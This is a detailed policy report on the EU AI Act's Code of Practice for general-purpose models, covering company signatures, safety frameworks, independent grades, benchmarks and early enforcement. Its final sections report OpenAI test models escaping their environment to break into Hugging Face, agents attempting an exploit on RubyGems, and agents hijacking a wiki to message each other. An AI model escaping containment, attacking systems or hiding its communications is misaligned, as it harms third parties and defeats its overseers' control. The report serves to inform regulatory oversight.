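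The Court of Justice could still rule that companies may not sign only some chapters, but a case seems unlikely because companies benefit from the choice and the Commission has accepted it. The choice was probably good for systemic risk, since xAI might well have signed nothing if it had been forced to take all three chapters or none.

The Commission also allows a developer that has no systemic-risk model, and no plans for one, to sign the Safety and Security chapter if it specifies which of its models it will apply the chapter to.

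### Meta's refusal

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced on LinkedIn on 18 July that the company would not sign the code. He wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", and that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the scope of the Act, as Kroet reported in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). LatestLY's *Meta Refuses To Sign EU's AI Code of Practice* adds that Kaplan cited the letter in which more than 40 large European businesses asked the Commission to "Stop the Clock".

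That letter supports Meta less than Kaplan implied, because its signatories wanted more time before the rules applied, whereas Kaplan objected that the code exceeds the law. His objection needed an example, but the published extracts from the post contain none. The best example would probably have been external evaluation, which Article 55 does not mention.

Kaplan's complaint about legal uncertainty was stronger, at least on the day he made it. The Commission had not yet assessed the code, lawyers disagreed about what would count as approval, and it was unclear how the AI Office would treat a signatory that broke a promise that went beyond the Act. But refusing to sign did not remove the uncertainty, because it left Meta with only Article 55, which is much vaguer than the code.

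In February, Meta had already ruled out signing, so the details of the final text can't have been its only reason for refusing. A year later, though, it signed the provider section of the Act's separate code on AI-generated content, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*.

The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, as Bertuzzi reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025). "Forcing" is too strong, since Meta declined without penalty. But the Commission did say openly that it would treat signatories and non-signatories differently.

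### What the Commission promised each side

The Commission set out the difference in its questions and answers:

| | Signatories | Companies that do not sign |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of compliance | They may rely on the code | They must use other adequate means and report their measures to the AI Office |
| Explanation | Their adherence shows what they are doing | The Office expects them to explain how their measures meet the Act's duties, for instance by a gap analysis |
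| Supervision | The Commission will focus on whether they adhere to the code | They may get more requests for information, and for access to test their models, throughout a model's life |
| Early shortcomings | The Office will assume good faith and help them catch up | The Commission made no comparable promise |
| Changing sides | They may withdraw at any time | They may sign at any time |

A gap analysis compares a company's own measures with those in the code, one by one. A developer that uses only its own staff for testing before release, for example, would note that the code normally requires independent external evaluators as well, then argue that its internal tests achieve the same end. The Commission offers gap analysis only as an example, so a company may explain its measures in another way. Still, a developer that rejected the code as overreach could have to justify every departure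 from it.

The European Commission says it will need more information from companies that did not sign the code, because it will know less about their methods and about any changes they make to a model after release. This is reasonable, since an official who receives a Framework and a Model Report in the expected form has fewer questions than one who receives something unfamiliar. However, the extra requests may not come, and the Commission has the same legal powers to question signatories.

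The promises to signatories are also looser than they first appear. A promise to "focus" on adherence does not rule out looking at anything else. Bertuzzi reported that signatories expected smaller fines, which the Act allows but does not guarantee. Under the promise of good faith, the AI Office "will not necessarily" treat a signatory as having broken the code if it has not carried out every commitment straight after signing. The Commission's example is the cybersecurity measures in Commitment 6, which a company could hardly install in the three weeks it had. The Commission did not say in its answer when this leniency would end or how much delay would be too much.

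A signatory can leave the code without giving notice or a reason, but it would keep all its duties under the Act and would have to prove compliance in the same way as Meta. Updates do not bind existing signatories automatically, because the AI Office will invite them to sign each new version. Each revision therefore gives companies another chance to refuse and restores some of the bargaining power they had in 2025. The Office will have to consider who might decline to sign before it adds a demanding new measure.

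### The list since then

The number of signatories rose and then fell. *GPAI Signatory Taskforce*, a newsletter of 3 February 2026, counted 29. That matches an earlier version of the European Commission's official list, which had 28 full signatories plus xAI. By September 2026 the list had only 21 full signatories plus xAI.

| Status | Companies |
|---|---|
| Full signatories on both lists | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI; also Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, IBM, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER |
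| Added | AI Studio Delta |
| No longer listed | Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa, Virtuo Turing |
| Safety and Security chapter only | xAI |

The Commission's page gives no reason for the eight departures. The companies may have withdrawn, as they were entitled to, or the AI Office may have removed firms that turned out not to develop general-purpose models. The second explanation is plausible because the Office had also let "potential future" providers sign, and some of the eight may never have become providers. None of them is known for models near the systemic-risk threshold, so their departure barely affects the Safety and Security chapter.

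Most of the 21 remaining signatories have signed a chapter on systemic risk that may never apply to them, so the number of signatories is a poor measure of the code's reach. The participation of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI matters much more.

Meta is still absent from the list of signatories, as are the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. The list names only companies that have signed, so it does not show whether an absent company studied the code and rejected it, as Meta did, or never replied to the invitation.

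## What providers did in the first year, August 2025 to July 2026

Most of the large signatories had published safety policies before their duties began on 2 August 2025, so many of the code's requirements matched practices they already claimed to follow. Over the next year OpenAI and Anthropic each published a second document, written with regulators in mind, that covers more kinds of risk than the company's own policy. The published documents are still vague about harmful manipulation, safety margins and outside testing. No company risked a fine, because the AI Office gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August 2026.

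### What companies already did

Anthropic published the first company policy of this kind in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar policies, and notes that regulators built on these policies. Some of the overlap between the code and company practice therefore exists because regulators borrowed from the companies.

In 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies for passages relevant to each measure under the 16 safety and security commitments in the code's third draft. Their paper, *Existing Industry Practice for the EU AI Act's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures*, reports relevant passages from at least five companies for most measures.

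That result shows that few of the draft's ideas were new to the industry, but not that most companies were already following them. Five is fewer than half of the companies studied, and a company may have committed to much less in a relevant passage than the measure requires. The researchers also relied on companies' written statements, which may differ from their practice, and said their comparison did not test legal compliance. The chairs then changed many of the measures before July.

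In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, made a closer comparison of five companies' policies with the measures in the final code. The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all predated August 2025, so they are a good guide to where those companies started.

The clearest gap was harmful manipulation, one of the four risks that every signatory must assess. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), only Google's policy included it, in a version published in September 2025, after Google signed the code. Anthropic had consulted experts on persuasive models and decided the capability was "not yet sufficiently understood" to include. OpenAI had tracked persuasion in its 2023 policy but dropped it in April 2025. Meta concentrated on cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.

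Few of the thresholds were measurable. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google mostly described in words what a dangerous model could do, and Anthropic admitted that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation*, 2025). xAI set numerical thresholds, which required its model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model lies.

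xAI's numbers are easy to check, but they measure the wrong thing. The code bases tiers mainly on what a model can do, whereas the first of xAI's limits measures how often the model refuses. A model could pass while knowing exactly how to make a pathogen, and anyone who got round its refusals would have that knowledge. The second limit is also very lenient, since it would accept a model that lied in 49 per cent of the tests.

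Meta refused to sign the code, but its own policy was stricter on one point. The policy required staff to stop developing a model that could "uniquely enable" a complete catastrophic scenario, while the final code does not require companies to name any capability that would make them stop development. The word "uniquely" weakens Meta's rule considerably, because the rule might not apply if a competitor's model could already enable the same attack.

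Companies also differed in how clearly they said who decides on a release. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) found that Anthropic gave the decision to its chief executive and a named safety officer, supervised by its board and a separate trust. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group made recommendations that the company's leaders could reject, and a board committee could reverse the leaders' decision. Google listed several councils. Meta referred to a "leadership team" without saying who belonged to it, and xAI named no oversight body.

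### The published frameworks compared

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, the public summary of the Framework it must send to the AI Office, on 28 May 2026. The table compares these two documents with the 2025 policies of Google and xAI.

| | OpenAI, May 2026 | Anthropic, December 2025 | Google, September 2025 | xAI, August 2025 |
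|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyber offence | Three tiers for each | Covered | Thresholds described in words | A numerical limit for biology and chemistry only |
| Loss of control | Three tiers, mostly "exploratory" | Covered | Partly exploratory | A numerical limit on dishonesty |
| Harmful manipulation | Covered, without tiers | Covered | An exploratory threshold | No threshold |
| Oversight | The board of OpenAI Ireland | The board and a trust, under the company's own policy | Several internal councils | No body named |

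OpenAI's document defines harmful manipulation but sets no tiers for it. OpenAI explains that it is "still in the early stages" of working out how to assess the risk, and that monitoring how people use a released model may work better than testing the model before release. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three specified risks but not for harmful manipulation.

This position is scientifically reasonable. An influence campaign depends on fake accounts, money and access to an audience, so a developer monitoring its own service may see signs that no laboratory test could reveal. But monitoring finds a campaign only after it has started, and it does not work at all for a model that people run on their own computers. The code requires tiers and an estimate for all four specified risks before release. OpenAI's unpublished Framework may contain more than the summary,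 but a company at such an early stage is unlikely to have a well-developed tier. Google's exploratory threshold is limited, but it gives its testers something to look for.

OpenAI's descriptions of its cyber tiers contain no numbers, although the company calls the tiers "measurable". A model reaches Tier 2 if, for example, it gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations", and Tier 3 if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The company says it sets test scores in advance that indicate when a model may have reached a tier, then makes a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. The descriptions do not include these scores, so outsiders cannot check how precise they are.

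The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown flaws in nearly every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks for them without human guidance. An OpenAI model with the same abilities would probably belong in Tier 3, OpenAI's highest tier. OpenAI would then have to write a fourth tier, because the code requires at least one above the model's current level.

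OpenAI gives a rule for safety margins but no figure. If it cannot rule out that a model has reached a threshold, it may treat the model as having done so. It also treats a test result as the least a model can do, since better tools might bring out more. Google designs its tests to give warning before a model reaches a threshold, so that it does not cross one unnoticed between rounds of testing. Both methods allow for mistakes in testing but do much less to account for how far the safeguards could fall short in practice, which the code's safety margin also has to cover.

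OpenAI's document doesn't forecast when its models might reach higher tiers, although the code requires a forecast in the Framework. The company may have given its forecast to the AI Office alone, as it is entitled to do. METR's sample *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), based on the code, includes such estimates for each risk. Publishing them would help people outside the industry prepare. For example, a bank or hospital could start repairing old systems if it knew a developer expected a Tier 3 model within six months.

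OpenAI's wording on outside testing is weaker still. It says it "may" ask external experts, including independent evaluators, for help, whereas the code normally requires independent evaluation before release. It also says it "may from time to time" run the lighter tests that the code requires at set points during development.

OpenAI seems to do more external testing than its wording commits it to. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, it had outsiders test the safeguards extensively. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute's reviewers ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because it worked with a range of external testers. OpenAI probably chose the cautious wording for legal reasons, to limit the public promises it could break. The wording matters mainly if OpenAI later decides to test less, because the document would give outsiders little to hold it to.

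Anthropic goes further than the code in one respect. The July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for outside review of the company's risk reports. The chairs dropped this kind of review from the code after the third draft.

OpenAI assigns oversight under the code to the directors of OpenAI Ireland, the subsidiary that legally provides its models in the EU. This makes clear who is responsible, and a European regulator can easily reach them. But the directors may be unable to stop a release that the parent company's leaders want, and may not have enough information to try. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 recommendations to OpenAI include removing its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group.

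OpenAI also published its own account of how its work fits the code, *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), on 31 July, two days before enforcement began. It lists the company's system cards, outside testers, safety policies and work with government institutes in the US and UK, but does not go through the code's measures one by one and never mentions manipulation. Its most concrete example is a programme that gives vetted security teams access to OpenAI's strongest cyber models, which resembles the staged access the code suggests as a safeguard. The account shows which practices OpenAI wants people to notice, but it is poor evidence that the company meets any particular measure.

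### How much of this the code caused

According to OpenAI's *A Primer on the EU AI Act*, signing the code "reinforces" measures the company had already pioneered. If that is right, much of what OpenAI did in the first year would have happened without a code.

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has required large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, whereas the EU code requires them to publish a summary at most. Anthropic presented its compliance framework as a response to the California law, and OpenAI wrote its document for both the law and the code. The California law is therefore probably a bigger reason than the EU code that the public can read these documents.

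California's SB 53 also seems to have lowered the level of harm that OpenAI considers. OpenAI's own policy defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its compliance document includes incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, the figures used in SB 53.

The treatment of harmful manipulation is better evidence of the code's influence, because SB 53 does not cover that risk. According to Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, its compliance framework assesses harmful manipulation, but the thresholds in its voluntary policy still cover only chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Anthropic most likely included manipulation in the compliance framework because of the law. This does not show how thoroughly it tests for manipulation.

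Having a voluntary policy separate from the compliance document could become a problem. OpenAI (2026) says that its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks and includes practices beyond what the law requires. If the company weakens that policy, the compliance document may stay the same, and the code will not preserve the stronger promise. Anthropic revised its voluntary policy five times between February and July 2026. The February version weakened the company's commitment to pause development. GovAI feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, but on balance it preferred honesty about a company's constraints to promises the company would not keep.

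The best evidence of what companies did is in the Model Reports they submit confidentially to the AI Office. Published system cards are a partial substitute. In its card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, Anthropic states that the model did not need the company's most comprehensive assessment because it was not "notably more capable" than earlier ones. Anthropic instead ran automated tests and compared the model with its predecessors.

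That test comes from Anthropic's own policy and differs from the code's test of whether a model is similarly safe or safer. Anthropic may have applied the code's test in its report to the AI Office. A company's report to the Office may be much better or much worse than its public document.

### Independent grades

The Future of Life Institute publishes the best-known independent grades of AI companies. For its July 2026 index, seven academics and governance experts graded nine companies using 37 indicators in six areas. Their evidence, all from before 4 June, consisted of public documents, benchmark results and answers to a survey that five of the companies completed. Each reviewer chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades without publishing the individual ones.

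Fortune (2025) reported that few grades in the previous edition, which covered eight companies, were above a C. The table shows both editions. The numerical scores run from 0 to 4.3.

| Company | Signed the Safety and Security chapter | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety frameworks, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ | C+ (2.66) | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C (2.28) | C+ |
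| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | C (2.01) | C |
| Meta | No | D | D+ (1.32) | C- |
| Z.ai | No | D | D- (0.88) | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- | D- (0.87) | D- |
| xAI | Yes | D | F (0.65) | D |
| DeepSeek | No | D | F (0.47) | F |
| Mistral | Yes | Not graded | F (0.33) | F |

Whether a company signed the code is a poor guide to its grade. The top three companies in the index have signed it, but so have two of the bottom three. Meta, the best-known company to refuse, scored higher than xAI and Mistral overall and on safety frameworks, even though the index gives credit for signing. Mistral was the first company to commit to the code, yet the reviewers recommended that it publish a full safety framework. The lack of a published framework does not prove a breach, since the code may not require publication, and the full duties apply only if Mistral has a model with systemic risk.

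No signatory's overall grade rose between the two editions. Small changes in grade mean little, because the institute added two indicators and reviewers could change the indicators' weights. xAI's fall is harder to attribute to these changes in method. The reviewers found nothing linking its thresholds to decisions about release, so a model could exceed one without any consequence. Such thresholds cannot support the decision on acceptable risk that the code requires.

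The reviewers also criticised the leaders, finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached a dangerous level. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it. The code partly replaces that system for the three signatories, because they must still hold back a model that fails their own criteria.

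The index is a poor measure of compliance with the code, and the institute does not offer it as one. It also covers military use, user privacy and plans for surviving superintelligence. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised, so a company that disagrees with the institute about the long-term future of AI can lose credit even if it follows every measure in the code. The column on safety frameworks is the most relevant to the code, and even there the best grade is a B-.

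### Benchmarks and the code's four risks

Two groups of researchers tried to connect the code to public benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions that developers use to compare models.

Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, examined whether these benchmarks test for the capabilities and tendencies that the code lists as sources of risk. They used a language model to match 194,955 questions from six benchmarks to the lists, after checking its accuracy on a sample of 597 questions that people had labelled. On average, 61.6 per cent of the questions relevant to the code concerned a model's tendency to make things up, and 31.2 per cent concerned its general reliability. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI on its own.

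The finding means that a company could fill its Model Report with high scores on all six familiar benchmarks and still provide no evidence about loss of control.

But the result depends heavily on which benchmarks the researchers chose. Well over half of the questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in subjects such as law and chemistry, which was not designed to test whether a model can escape its developer's control. The researchers left out coding tests and the SecureBio tests that OpenAI and Anthropic use for biological risks. Large developers also run private tests for dangerous capabilities. The study therefore shows that general benchmarks are insufficient, which the code already assumes when it calls for tests designed around particular risk scenarios, but it does not show that companies fail to run such tests.

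Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, selected 1,188 questions from 19 benchmarks that bear on the code's four specified risks and tested 18 models on them. The results are on a public website, the EuroSafeAI Systemic Risk Index.

A public benchmark may be in a model's training data, so the researchers did not count answers to the original questions. They reworded each question in several ways without changing the harm it involved. They also built it into a longer scenario with documents, an earlier conversation and pressure to finish a task. Two language models graded the answers that needed judgement, and their grades matched human graders' about as closely as the human graders' matched each other.

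The website can show a model's average score or its score on the worst version of each question. Suppose a model refuses four versions of a request for help with a cyberattack and agrees to the fifth. Its average looks good, but an attacker who tried all five would get help. Counting only the worst answers lowered scores by 14 to 37 points. Some of that drop may come from the rewording, because a human checker found that 17 per cent of the sampled rewordings had altered the harm.

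Anthropic came first with 73.5 points out of 100, followed by OpenAI with 67.5 and xAI with 59.6. Google had 50.9, Meta 33.9 and Mistral 17.9. Seven of the nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, did worst on harmful manipulation, the risk their published frameworks also cover least. This match is suggestive, but the manipulation scores are the least reliable, because the checker found that rewording changed the meaning of manipulation questions more often than that of others.

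xAI's third place looks odd beside its failing grade from the Future of Life Institute. The institute graded how the company manages risk, while Emmerson and colleagues graded how its models answer. A company can train a model to refuse dangerous requests without having any procedure for deciding whether to release it. The code requires both the safeguard and the procedure.

A high score on the index is also different from a low risk. A weak model that agrees to everything will score badly, although it may be unable to do much harm, while a very capable model that usually refuses will score well and could be far more dangerous when it does not. The website therefore lets users take capability into account with this formula:

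score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

Here s is the model's safety score, c is its capability on a scale of 0 to 100, and w is the weight that the user gives to capability. In an invented example, one model has a safety score of 80 and a capability of 60, and another has 60 and 20. If w is 0, the first model leads by 80 to 60. If w is 0.5, the first scores √(80 × 40), or about 57, and the second leads with √(60 × 80), or about 69. The code does not specify which weight is right. Of the 21 people who tried the website, only ten were confident that they understood what a score does not represent.

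### The Signatory Taskforce

The AI Office and the signatories set up a Signatory Taskforce on 30 January 2026 to help signatories apply the code consistently. The Office chairs it. Most signatories joined, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*. Members can comment on draft guidance, discuss new research and ask outsiders for their views. The rules require only one meeting a year, but the Taskforce had held four by 17 July.

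At the fourth meeting, the AI Office explained how companies could assess a model's risks using information about how people use it. CADE reported that the Office presented this information as a possible complement to testing before release. OpenAI's approach to harmful manipulation relies on monitoring much more heavily than that. If the Office holds to its view, OpenAI will need a way to test for manipulation before it releases a model.

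At the same meeting, the Office told companies to reserve marginal-risk clauses for exceptional circumstances, with appropriate safeguards. Nine days earlier, Anthropic had published a version of its policy with an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

There is a good case for settling such questions in a group, because if the Office answered each company privately, two companies could receive different answers without knowing it. A shared reading of the code also makes it easier for the Office to compare companies' reports. The arrangement is more open than the provider workshops held during the drafting, since the Office publishes a list of participants and there are public accounts of at least some meetings.

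The drawback is that the companies have an interest in the answer, and people with the opposite interest are mostly absent. This matters far more for marginal-risk clauses than for questions such as how to format a report, because a company gains from being allowed to take more risk when its rivals do, while the public bears the danger. Companies that have not signed, such as Meta, also miss the discussion, though they too may have to persuade the Office that their methods are adequate.

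Short public summaries of the meeting leave the marginal-risk clause unclear. CADE's first account describes the clause as letting a company advance its models' capabilities in response to a competitor, which could mean building a stronger model with the same safeguards. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* describes a company possibly changing its safety approach, which could mean dropping some of the safeguards. Neither account explains what would count as exceptional or which safeguards would be appropriate. The companies in the meeting may have learned more, in which case they know the rule's limits better than anyone who might complain that they had broken it.

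The AI Office could keep the Taskforce and avoid this problem by publishing its interpretation, with reasons, whenever a question affects how much risk a company may take. The European Commission did something similar in its October 2026 analysis of Commitment 8. Publishing interpretations of marginal-risk clauses is more urgent, because a company is most likely to invoke one while racing to release a new model.

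## Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the legal duties underlying the code since 2 August 2026. By early December it had fined nobody and had used only the mildest of its new powers, formal requests for information.

### What the Commission can now do

The enforcement powers come from four articles of the Act, which 高 (2026) describes in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, written for the Chinese business news service Yicai. The AI Office does most of the enforcement work, but the Commission makes the decisions.

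| Article | Power |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information from a provider |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it |
| 93 | Require a provider to take measures, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| 101 | Fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Commission may evaluate a model to check whether its provider complies, but only if the information it has already demanded is insufficient. It may also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the scientific panel. In both cases the AI Office must first consult the AI Board.

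Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 still have until August 2027 to comply. This extension covers Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, but not OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out five days after the cut-off. The delay matters little for systemic risk, since the most capable models all came out after that date.

The four powers apply to models. The Commission's procedural rules for cases about AI systems were still a draft on 19 November, the date of the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*.

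### From a broken commitment to a fine

The Commission can fine a provider only for intentionally or negligently infringing the Act or obstructing the Commission's supervision, so breaking the code is not in itself an offence.

Suppose a signatory releases a model without using independent external evaluators. In its Model Report, it claims the exception for models that are similarly safe or safer, although the new model scores much higher on hacking benchmarks than the old one. The exception doesn't apply, so the company has broken its commitment, but the Commission cannot fine it for breaking that commitment.

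The legal question is whether the company's own testing was good enough for Article 55. The AI Office would probably begin by demanding the test records and an explanation. The company might answer that its testers were as skilled as any outsider and had more time with the model. A non-signatory would argue this way to show that it complied by other adequate means, and the Office would have to consider the argument.

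If the answers left real doubt, the Office could test the model itself or hire experts to do so. If they found that the model could break into networks the company thought were secure against it, that would be good evidence that the company's testing fell short of the state of the art, and perhaps that it had failed to mitigate a systemic risk. But if the Office's results matched the company's, the Commission's case would be weak, even though the company had broken a promise.

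A worrying result would also let the Commission require the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model, before imposing any fine. If the company offered commitments, the Commission could make them binding and close the matter. Before fining the company, the Commission would have to send it preliminary findings and hear its reply. The company could then challenge the fine in the Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

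Obstruction is much easier to prove, because the Commission needs to show only that an answer was misleading, not that a model is dangerous. In 2017 it fined Facebook €110 million under the EU's merger rules for giving misleading information about its takeover of WhatsApp, but left the takeover in place. The first fine under Article 101 could well be for obstruction.

### The first requests for information

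Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, dates the first requests to 24 August. The Commission published no list of recipients. The nearest thing to an official account is an interview with Henna Virkkunen in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (26 August). Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week.

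The Commission asked some developers of "the most advanced" models how they protect their models and physical infrastructure, including against theft by people or AI. It also asked how much access they give external evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. The companies had not published the required summary of their training data or not answered earlier, informal questions.

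According to Mätzler, the AI Office asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions about Article 55. The requests as a whole suggested that it expected every provider, by August, to have checked which class its models fall into, drafted its documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the code or found another way to comply.

Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, dates Virkkunen's confirmation to 29 August and reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and more than 30 other companies received requests focused on systemic risk. The date is too late, since Euractiv had published the interview three days earlier. The number probably comes from the copyright requests, because far fewer than 30 companies are known to develop models with systemic risk. The three names may be right, but Virkkunen named no companies, and none of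 the three immediately replied when Euractiv asked them.

Virkkunen said some providers had received no formal questions because the Commission had been in close contact with them for months. A company that had already answered informal questions could therefore avoid formal ones, which is a practical reward for cooperating. She did not say whether these companies had signed the code.

According to Mätzler, the documents were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, that phrase means a first request that a company need not answer, although it can be fined for a misleading answer. The AI Office seems to be following the same pattern. According to Euractiv, if a company does not reply, the Commission can send a second request and can fine the company if it ignores that one too.

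### Complaints, whistleblowers and a unit of 36

The Commission has also opened three channels through which other people can report problems:

- a complaint tool, which any person or organisation can use to report a suspected infringement that falls under the AI Office's exclusive authority;
- a channel for downstream providers who believe that a model's developer has neglected its duties on matters such as documentation, copyright or cybersecurity;
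- a confidential whistleblower tool for people who work with a provider.

The whistleblower tool is probably the most useful one for systemic risk. An outsider can see that a chatbot gives dangerous answers, but not that a company shortened its tests or that its risk committee approves everything. Because the code does not require protection from retaliation, a worker who uses the tool must rely mainly on the EU's whistleblowing law.

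Downstream providers, the firms that build products on a model, may notice that an update has weakened a safeguard or that the documentation is wrong. But they may hesitate to complain about a developer they depend on and can't easily replace.

The AI Office needs this help because it has few people to look for problems itself. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff, as Stan reported, about a third of the number the code's chairs had recommended for the Office's AI safety unit. If six officials worked on each of the four specified risks for the code's suggested 20 business days, one model would occupy two-thirds of the unit for a month, and the large developers release new models several times a year. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026) nevertheless described the August change as making Brussels the world's top AI regulator.

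The Office can appoint independent experts, and it has recruited a lead scientific adviser to support its testing. But it will still have to take most of what companies tell it on trust. In an open letter described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), The Future Society and two other non-profits objected that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about, for example, how much compute a company used or how its model performed in tests.

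This priority is sensible because officials who can repeat even a few tests, chosen without warning, give every company a reason to report all its tests accurately.

### The July incident and the duty to report

OpenAI acknowledged that in July 2026, models it was testing escaped their test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face's systems (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). The incident was the first serious test of whether a developer would tell the AI Office when something went wrong.

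The code's five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach fits this incident best. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in without knowing which model was behind it, and OpenAI publicly identified its own models the following week, on 21 July. If OpenAI found out that day, it had until 26 July to report, but the deadline was earlier if it already suspected its models, which seems likely since it needed time to investigate.

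OpenAI did report the incident to the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September. Euractiv does not say when OpenAI reported it, so it is unclear from the article whether OpenAI met the deadline.

Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur for the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, and 高 reports that he urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. If the Office received OpenAI's report before the blog post appeared, Benifei was wrong about the Office, though still right about almost everyone else, including Parliament. Since incident reports can stay confidential, MEPs and possible victims depend on what a company or the Commission chooses to tell them.

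In September, independent security researchers reported that in May OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software library, and had tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used the library for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' other claims. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report.

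In the other case, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki in the spring and used it to message each other. Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported this either. But The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, relaying Reuters, quotes Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirming that OpenAI had reported it.

The Next Web's version is more convincing because it names the official who confirmed the report, Regnier. He also warned that incident reports are "not just a tick-box", which is apparently the warning that Euractiv dates to early September. If so, OpenAI had filed its report before Euractiv wrote that there was none. Regnier would not say when the report arrived. If OpenAI recognised its agents' involvement in the spring and reported it only in late summer, it missed every deadline in the code by months.

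Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may interpret "serious incident" narrowly. That interpretation is defensible in the RubyGems case, because the Act's definition requires an incident to lead to one of the listed harms, and an unsuccessful attempt to exploit a flaw may not have harmed anyone. A regulator would still want to know about the attempt, because an agent that fails once may succeed later. Under the code, developers report near misses only in the final report on a serious incident, which is too late to prevent it.

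In mid-September, OpenAI disclosed further cases of unexpected behaviour and announced an internal system for reporting incidents faster. This may help, but OpenAI still decides which incidents are serious enough to report to the AI Office.

### Whether the Act covers models in testing

Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, therefore concludes that the incident probably falls outside the reporting duty. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that it was reportable but future incidents may not be.

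Huxiu finds the same gap in the Act's definitions of a general-purpose model and a provider, both of which depend on a model reaching the market. Together, these definitions could leave a company free of the duties in Article 55 while it tests its most dangerous model before release.

That is a serious gap, but it may not apply to July's incident. Stan reported that one of the two models was Sol, OpenAI's flagship. If Sol was already available in Europe and OpenAI was testing the version it sold, the exemption for testing before release would cover only the other model. An escape by two unreleased models would be much harder to bring under the Act, which supports Herbosch's concern about future incidents.

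Article 2(8) also excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption. The Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. An accidental escape doesn't fit that description well, even though this one involved Hugging Face's real systems.

A better argument comes from Article 55 itself, which covers risks from a model's *development* as well as from its release or use. The word "development" would have little effect if nothing that happened during that stage could ever count. On this reading, once a company has released a model, it must also answer for how it handled the risks while developing it. This reading still doesn't cover models that a company never releases.

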